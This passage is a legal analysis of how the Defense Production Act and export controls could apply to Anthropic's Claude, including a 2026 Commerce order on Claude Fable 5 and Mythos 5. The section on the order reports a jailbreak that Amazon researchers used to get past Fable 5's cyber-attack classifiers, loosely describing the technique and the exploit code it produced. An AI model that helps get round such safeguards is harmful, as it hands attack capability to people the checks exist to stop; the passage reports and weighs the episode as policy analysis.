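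Hegseth never issued an order under the Act. When Anthropic didn't give way, he turned to a power to exclude suppliers from government work. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the military can't do without Claude and the other that Claude is a danger to the military. Rozenshtein noticed the contradiction before the deadline, when Hegseth was already calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

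A threat to use this Act can work without an order. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power may be "sufficient leverage" to get results through consultation, and the same was true of the wartime phone calls in *Eastern Air Lines*. Other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by then. But Anthropic refused, so it matters what an order could have required. That depends on what the Pentagon wanted, which Hegseth didn't specify in public.

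### Selling the existing service first

Under the mildest demand, Anthropic would have sold the same Claude that other customers buy, under the same usage policy, but given the government's requests priority. This is the normal use of Title I, and Rozenshtein treats the authority as well established. Neither ground for refusal would apply, because Anthropic would be selling an existing service on its regular terms. A compelled-speech claim would also be weak, because the company already offered the same service to the public.

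Developers run their models on a limited stock of specialised chips, so a large enough rated order would slow the service for other customers or push some of them off it. The Act would shield Anthropic from those customers' claims. But if the government took so much capacity that it was in effect deciding which civilians could use Claude, Anthropic could argue that officials were controlling the civilian market and had to make the stricter findings first. Ordinary military use is unlikely to reach that point.

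This demand also wouldn't have settled the dispute. The Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the conditions.

### Selling it without the contractual limits

A second possible order would have removed the usage restrictions from the contract without changing the model. Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand. The government's best argument is that Claude without the restrictions is the same product, because its weights and abilities are the same and only the contract terms change. Government lawyers could present this as a priority order, or they could rely on the allocation power, which lets the President act "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. A condition that the military may use the service for any lawful purpose fits that wording quite naturally.

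Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them, so the Pentagon would be asking for something the company doesn't supply. Even if a version without the limits counts as the same product, the regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. The government's reply to both points is that the Commerce Department can direct the company to accept the order anyway. Hegseth could have placed a rated order himself, but he would have needed the Commerce Secretary's cooperation to override the grounds for refusing it, because a 2012 executive order gives that secretary the Act's authority over most industrial goods and services.

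The allocation route is also difficult because Commerce's regulations reserve it for cases where supply is too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or where relying on those orders would badly disrupt the economy. Claude was not obviously in short supply for the Pentagon. The government could amend the regulation, since Congress exempted the Act's administration from most of the APA's procedural rules, but a hurried change to win one dispute would give Anthropic evidence of pretext. *Steuart* would also help Anthropic if the record suggested that officials meant to punish it for refusing.

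Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who had earlier studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the broad allocation clause favours the government. He is probably right about the text, but the history weighs against the government, and under *Bunte Brothers* a judge may consider it. The Pentagon has wanted wider rights in its contractors' software and technical data for decades, and it has generally bargained for them or gone to Congress. If officials had thought they could remove a supplier's licence terms by allocating its product to themselves, they had many chances to try. The government could answer that bargaining usually worked and was easier than a fight, which fairly explains some of the disuse but perhaps not all of it.

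The major questions doctrine would help Anthropic less than it might hope, since the order would concern one company and military purchasing, where the doctrine is weakest. The Act is also explicitly about directing private business, so the case would differ greatly from the one in which the Supreme Court struck down tariffs days before Hegseth's threat. Compelled speech is also a weak objection at this stage. The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that law schools did not endorse the military's policies by giving its recruiters the same access as other employers. Supplying a tool to a customer whose purposes a company dislikes seems closer to giving recruiters access than to being made to recite a slogan.

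### Retraining the model

Dropping the contract terms might not give the Pentagon everything it wanted, because Claude is trained to refuse some requests and would still refuse them whatever the contract allowed. The most extreme demand would therefore be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to comply with those requests.

The government has a textual argument even here, because the Act covers services as well as goods and defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. Retraining Claude for defence could count as such development. Officials could add that agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that a company can be made to accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make. They would also point to the ventilators as an example.

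Baker rejects the agencies' view. If Congress had meant to allow this, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to the agencies' reading. A retrained Claude also looks much more like a new product than Claude under a different contract does. The definition of services would be a weak basis for such an order, because it describes the kinds of work the Act covers but leaves open whether a firm that doesn't do that work for outside customers must start. General Motors had agreed to make ventilators before the government ordered it to.

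The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt, in 2015 and 2016, to get court orders making Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute that lets courts issue orders in aid of their own jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused, concluding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which explicitly grants a power to compel. But the Brooklyn ruling shows how a judge may react when the government orders a company to build something it considers harmful to its own product.

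The demand for retraining raises a serious compelled-speech objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated some of the choices that social media companies make in arranging users' posts as protected expression. Anthropic could argue that deciding what Claude will and won't say or help with is a similar editorial choice, and that retraining would force it to write values it rejects into its own work. The government would reply that a model's output in a classified military system is the operation of a tool, and that no listener would take it for Anthropic's opinion. Several justices in *Moody* doubted how far the protection extends when an algorithm makes the choices, so the point is unsettled. Compelled speech would still be the company's best constitutional argument, and it would give a judge a reason to read an ambiguous statute narrowly and avoid the constitutional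 question. The government would be more likely to lose on retraining than on either of the other two demands.

Anthropic might not have won quickly. Bullock expected a company in its position to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. That plan works for an order to change contract terms, which the company can later reverse, but it works poorly for an order to retrain a model, because a later victory would not get back a model that Anthropic had already handed over without its safeguards.

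### Renewal after September 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. Congress has let it lapse twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. When Hegseth made his threat, it was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

Congress renewed the Act, but only for ten weeks. Section 2004 of the stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and makes no other change to the Act. The Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports, and it became law on 2 September. If the December date passes without another extension, Title I and the information power lapse. A few provisions are permanent, according to the Congressional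 Research Service (2026), including the foreign-investment statute and the immunity for companies that complied with past orders.

Only the House had passed a longer renewal, in an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2031. The bill passed by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Senate's version was stalled in July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

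A separate House bill, which the Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would let the President use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000 and set up a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI. An amendment to the defence bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, proposed similar limits and a one-year cap on controlling a material's civilian distribution.

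The emergency condition would rule out an order like the one Hegseth threatened if its only basis were a contract dispute. But the condition would not be much of an obstacle to a determined administration, because Presidents declare emergencies easily.

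## Export controls on software and chips

Like the Defense Production Act, export controls long depended on temporary laws. Congress passed a series of them starting in 1949, and whenever one expired, the President kept the regulations in force under IEEPA, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made the Commerce Department's power permanent. Officials can use it on any item that might leave the country or reach a foreigner inside it.

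### Lists, uses and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, keeps the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive goods, software and technical information into numbered entries. Each entry has a stated reason for control, such as national security, which determines which countries an exporter needs a licence for. Most ordinary products are not on the list and ship without a licence.

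Even an unlisted product can need a licence, depending on who will receive it and how they will use it. The bureau's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that generally can't receive American exports without a licence. Other rules require a licence for certain uses, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, some military uses, and supercomputers in China.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*), giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The definition covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa does. The June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models extended to the company's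 foreign employees, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*.

The transfer has to involve a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines this as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receiving either in a spoken or written exchange. Seeing a machine is not a release if the visitor learns nothing controlled from it. Using a program over the internet is also different from receiving its code. Since 2009 Commerce has advised companies that letting a foreign customer run computations on their servers is not in itself an export.

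The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it directly, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security must find an unacceptable risk that the company's product will end up in one of the restricted uses or with a restricted user. Notice can be oral, with a written version to follow within two working days. The requirement applies at once, and under an older text of the bureau's rules on weapons-related uses, the company must also halt shipments already in transit. Commerce doesn't publish the letters, so the public usually learns of one when the company has to tell its investors.

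The US Commerce Department had restricted exports by letter before it sent such letters to the makers of AI chips. By the early 2000s, a computer exporter needed a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security had "individually informed" it that a particular sale would aid a weapons programme, according to the bureau's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. In 2020, Commerce used letters to restrict sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

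### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and body armour. Officials who were accustomed to licensing military hardware now had to decide whether a person needed government permission to publish a few pages of code.

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn tested the export controls on encryption by asking the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several encryption methods. The department said it did not control the book's export. A week later, Karn asked about a diskette with the same code, and the department classed the diskette as a munition.

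Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey dismissed his claim that it was irrational to treat the diskette differently from the book, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what counts as a munition. That bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Richey considered Karn's free speech claim and assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. He applied a fairly lenient test because he found that the government was restricting the diskette to keep foreign targets from hiding their messages from American intelligence, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet, but Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to look into it.

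Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had much more success in challenging the controls. He had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a one-way hash function into an encryption method. A one-way hash function scrambles any input into a short, fixed-length output that is very hard to reverse. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle partly to show it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a plain English version of it and, at first, his academic paper.

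Bernstein sued in February 1995. The next year, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes as the first such ruling. She then found the licensing system unconstitutional. After President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, she found Commerce's new rules unconstitutional too.

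A divided Ninth Circuit panel agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher treated the licence as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts rarely accept. Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard she thought barely limited them. The 90-day deadline for a decision no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

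The government mainly argued that source code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine. Fletcher answered that cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She also thought the argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that should not give officials the power to license speech. Her opinion left open whether object code has the same protection.

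The last of the three plaintiffs, Peter Junger, taught a law course on computers and wanted to post encryption code on its website. Commerce let him export the printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people also can't read. The judges said a court may consider what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons, and that national security can outweigh the speaker's interest if the government shows that the harm is real. The record did not contain enough to decide whether it did so here, so they sent the case back without ruling on whether Junger should win.

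### Why the encryption cases never finished

The government changed the rules while the appeals were under way, and none of the three plaintiffs got a final ruling on the rules he had challenged. In *Karn v. Department of State*, the D.C. Circuit had already told the trial judge to reconsider Karn's case after the move to Commerce, because the new regulations rested on IEEPA, where the ban on reviewing munitions decisions did not apply. The government then argued in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* that his claim "remains unreviewable" for other reasons.

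In September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, the White House announced that it would loosen the controls. Two weeks later the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear his case before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. In January 2000 Commerce let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The Ninth Circuit returned the case to Patel without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 she held that he had no standing to challenge them.

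Commercial and political pressure might have been enough to make officials retreat without any lawsuit. American software companies were losing foreign sales to rivals who could offer stronger encryption, and more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Fear of losing in court may also have played a part, since the timing fits and a Supreme Court ruling for Bernstein could have damaged the whole licensing system. The government gave up little of its legal position, since it kept the licensing power and escaped a binding ruling in the Ninth Circuit. *Junger* is still good law, but only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit.

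### Section 4817 and emerging technologies

The 2018 Act includes a separate procedure for new technologies. Section 4817 requires the President to run a continuing process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already on certain other lists. The Act doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational". The departments must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how export controls would affect American research, and whether the controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period.

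Commerce must then control whatever the process identifies, at least by requiring a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. It may use "interim controls", and Congress gave the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export", which would cover a letter to one company.

A company that received such a letter could argue that Commerce may not send one before public comment, because it may control only technology identified through a process that includes such comment. The government would reply that interim controls would be pointless if officials had to wait for the whole process to finish. The statute's wording favours the company, though the government's argument is plausible. Section 4817 also excludes anything that IEEPA's exceptions protect, including informational materials under the Berman Amendment, and Commerce need not require a licence for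 finished products that a company generally offers to its customers.

The procedure began in November 2018, when Commerce asked for public comment on 14 broad categories, including quantum technology (Ambrose 2018) and artificial intelligence. The first controls that followed, in May 2019, were much narrower. They restricted five items that Commerce described as emerging technologies, including encryption designed to resist quantum computers. All five came from an agreement among the 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and related technology.

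In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software for analysing satellite images to any country except Canada. The software lets a user train a neural network to find objects such as vehicles or houses. Many lawyers treated the control as the first real use of section 4817, but it is doubtful evidence that the department had used that section to act alone, because the department put the software in a holding category it had created in 2012 for items that give a significant military or intelligence advantage. The rule is better described as the first American control on AI software imposed without allies after the 2018 Act.

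Commerce later used the section for some chemicals, chip materials and chip-design software, mostly after other countries had agreed to similar controls. It never produced the broad list that Congress seemed to expect. Companies and universities objected that controls on whole fields would drive research abroad, and by 2022 the department had stopped trying to separate "emerging" technologies from "foundational" ones. It also had trouble finding expertise. In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI, urged Commerce to consult outside experts on every proposed control of this kind.

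The simplest explanation for the disuse of section 4817 is that Commerce rarely needed it. The rest of the Act lets the department add an item to the control list without finding the technology essential to national security or inviting comments first. The disuse is therefore weak evidence about the section's scope.

### The letters to Nvidia

On 26 August 2022, the US Commerce Department informed Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, by letter that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, the forthcoming H100 or any future chip of similar performance to China or Russia. The department cited the risk of military use. Nvidia had expected about $400 million in affected sales to China that quarter. Its rival AMD received a similar letter. Within days, the government allowed Nvidia to continue some development work in China and to use its Hong Kong facility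 for a year.

Six weeks later Commerce turned the restriction into a public rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It also notified the public that Americans needed a licence to support the production of certain chips in China, extending to everyone a type of notice meant for particular companies.

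The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia reduced the data-exchange speed and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dropped the data-exchange threshold that October, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but fast memory, so it was still useful for running trained AI models.

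On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, this time because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump directly, and in July the company said the government had promised it licences. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return. AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. The arrangement was legally awkward, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. But Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to object, wanted the licences. Few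 H20s were sold under the deal, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the sales. The next month the administration put a 25% import tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers, which avoids an export tax, at least in form.

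Nvidia did not sue over the letters or the payments. It complied within days each time, redesigned its products and bargained.

### Why exporters seldom sue

The main legal reason is the 2018 Act's exemption from APA review, which appears in the U.S. Code as section 4821, *Administrative procedure* (2024). Because of this exemption, Nvidia could not have asked a judge whether Commerce had explained its decision, considered alternatives or relied on sound evidence. The section also frees Commerce, with narrow exceptions, from having to invite comments on new rules.

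An exporter can still claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. *Court Finds Jurisdiction Over Department of Commerce Reversal of Export Control Denial* (Mehnert, 1988) reported that courts allowed such claims in export cases even under the older statutes. But the agency must have broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", and an ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The judges in *Federal Express* called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the Supreme Court repeated the phrase in 2025.

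FedEx paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it helped with 53 illegal shipments of aircraft parts and equipment to recipients in France and Pakistan who were on the Entity List. Its screening software flagged a recipient only if the name matched exactly. FedEx then sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish a courier for helping with a violation it didn't know about. It lost because nothing in the Act clearly barred such penalties. *Contrary to National Security*, a law journal article on individual export controls, suggests that FedEx might have had more success under the APA.

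The D.C. Circuit's ruling eleven days later in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) is even more discouraging for the target of a first use. Commerce announced in 2012 that it could put human rights abusers on the Entity List, but it listed nobody on that ground until October 2019. In 2020 it listed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, for using forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denied. The Act requires Commerce to list threats under a policy covering weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure, and mentions human rights in a different paragraph. Judge Gregory Katsas found enough authority in a catch-all clause that lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. He did not consider the seven years of disuse in his reasoning. Under ordinary review a judge might have asked why Congress specified one set of threats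 at all, but this test leaves little room for that question.

*Loper Bright* probably does little for exporters here, because the stricter test they face comes from the lack of any right to APA review. Moloney (2025) wants to preserve Commerce's authority but criticises Entity List decisions for poor transparency and long delays. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that trade controls are a foreign affairs function outside the APA. A former official told Export Compliance Daily that this would make little immediate difference to export rules because they already had an exemption (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025).

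FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described a constitutional claim as about the only way for an exporter to get into court. Bernstein's claim succeeded because his export was a publication. A company that sells chips has no comparable speech claim, and courts have generally held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries.

Companies also have reason to stay out of court because they will need the same officials to approve their next product. In 1996 the National Research Council reported that software vendors felt "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so had good reason not to complain publicly.

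### Model weights on the control list

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips. The United States and 18 allies could buy them fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out.

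The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the allied countries. Commerce exempted any model whose weights were already public and promised to raise the threshold as public models improved.

That exemption made a challenge like Bernstein's unlikely. A developer that keeps its weights secret isn't trying to publish them, so it would struggle to call the licence a prior restraint. Weights also resemble object code more than source code, because people can't read them to learn an idea the way cryptographers read a program. A rule against posting weights openly would have raised a harder question, and under *Junger* the government would at least have had to show that the harm was real.

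Nvidia publicly attacked the rule and Microsoft asked the new administration to change it, but neither sued. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. It promised a replacement for the chip controls but did not mention one for the controls on model weights.

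## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department stopped enforcing its control on model weights in May 2025, which left it with no working export rule for AI models. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter. The US government had never used export controls this way. Most of the people the order cut off had no copy of the models and only typed questions into them, so lawyers soon asked whether Anthropic had been exporting anything.

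### Eighteen days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

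Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

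Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the new models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

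Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order until the evening of 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

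### Two accounts of the bypass

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Other companies also warned the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

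David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and he presented the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had brought on the controls.

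Anthropic said the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

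By 30 June Anthropic had gone through the Amazon report with officials, and it now said that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which its first statement did not mention. But in Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those results are right, they badly weaken the claim that withholding Fable 5 kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

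More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter is weaker evidence about the bypass than the number of signatures suggests, because Luta Security, a cybersecurity firm that supported it, acknowledged that colleagues in the industry had not yet read Amazon's paper and were mainly worried that defenders would lose a good tool.

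Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic judged it by the output, which an attacker could get elsewhere. An official could reasonably worry more about what else the technique might unlock. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so the safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking skills from the public, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Still, the company says Amazon's technique exposed no such skills, and officials gave no public evidence that it had.

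Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is less clear. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, and that the administration contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the letter. If that timing is right, any refusal came within hours. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June when officials had first raised their concern and whether they had given Anthropic a chance to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)).

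They also asked whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard. GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 had done, yet OpenAI got no such letter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Claude, publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. The suspicion is understandable, although two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model.

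### Foreign spies and everyone else

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a Commerce regulation, section 744.22(b), which lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order also applied to citizens of Canada and Britain, which are not among those countries.

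The government's best argument for such breadth is the risk of diversion. Intelligence officers can work through a front company or hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Even the R Street Institute, which attacked the order, stresses how easily users can fake their location. If Anthropic couldn't tell a Canadian programmer from a Russian officer, the government could argue that every foreign account carried that risk. Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

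But a Russian officer can pose as an American just as easily, and an American can forward the model's answers abroad. By the same reasoning, Commerce could restrict sales to Americans, which nobody thinks an export statute allows. It would also make the regulation's country list pointless, because any product available online could pass through any country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. The 2022 letter to Nvidia covered only China and Russia.

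The 26 June letter also weakens the government's argument. Lutnick approved named organisations and their foreign staff once he had time to draw up a list, so a worldwide ban wasn't the only workable order. His lawyers could answer that he needed the two weeks, and the regulation doesn't expressly require the narrowest measure. But a judge free to choose the better reading would probably confine the regulation to the countries it lists, or at least require evidence of diversion through other countries.

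### Interim controls without the process

Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1), the provision for interim controls on emerging technologies. This provision would solve the geographical problem because it does not limit how many countries a control may cover. It also lets Commerce act by letter.

The dispute is about whether Commerce could act before completing the section's interagency process and public comment period. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had completed that process and, if not, on what authority he had skipped it.

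A new model with unusual hacking skills strongly supports the government's argument that interim controls can't wait for consultation. But Commerce listed artificial intelligence as a candidate field for controls in November 2018, so it had more than seven years to decide which abilities were worrying enough to control. If the government tested Fable 5 before launch, it had even less reason to be surprised by the model's skills.

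In the lawsuit over the order, the plaintiff argued that section 4817's exception for informational materials protected Fable 5 (*Harvard Law Review*, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). A chatbot's written answers fit the exception more easily than the model behind them, and most foreign customers received only the answers. But the government can reply, as it could under IEEPA, that each answer is custom work. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points to an exemption in the export regulations for widely disseminated software. That argument looks weaker because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never distributed copies.

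Switching to IEEPA itself wouldn't have helped the government much. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, which is closer to what Lutnick wanted. But IEEPA's exception for informational materials would have applied directly, and President Trump's 2019 emergency over information technology was mainly about foreign products entering the country.

### Whether an answer releases a model

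A licence requirement applies only if there is an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the order relies on the theory of a deemed export, which requires a "release" of controlled technology or source code. Lutnick's letter treated use of the models as a release, which is the most vulnerable part of its legal basis.

Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and access to it as a service. Weights are the easiest case for the government, since an engineer who handles them has the technology itself. When a customer asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's servers, so a rule about weights would have affected hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that it might also shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

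Commerce's past statements weigh against its position on access. It repeated its 2009 advice on remote computing in 2011 and 2014, and all three opinions are still on its website. In 2016 it added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release either. These statements are better evidence of the power's limits than disuse alone, because Commerce considered the question and told the industry that the power did not reach this far.

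The government's most interesting reply is that a foreign user can gradually receive a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. Distillation means sending a model an enormous number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek of China, of doing this to its models.

*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending either source code or object code out of the country can require a licence. A simpler objection is that distillation takes many prompts. That risk could justify limiting volume or monitoring for suspicious accounts, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian programmer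 from asking one question.

Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign customer, Anthropic would plainly have released that information, since the customer could read it. This is the government's best theory, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning every answer, officials would have to show that the safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones, which depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. Lutnick instead put the licence requirement on the models and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not identify any controlled item that they help people to develop or use.

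The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce regulate remote access to items under export control. Critics of the order ask why the House would vote to grant a power that Commerce already had. The government can reply that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and that a vote by one chamber in 2026 proves little about what Congress meant in 2018. Both points are fair, but the department's own opinions are stronger evidence on whether it already had the power.

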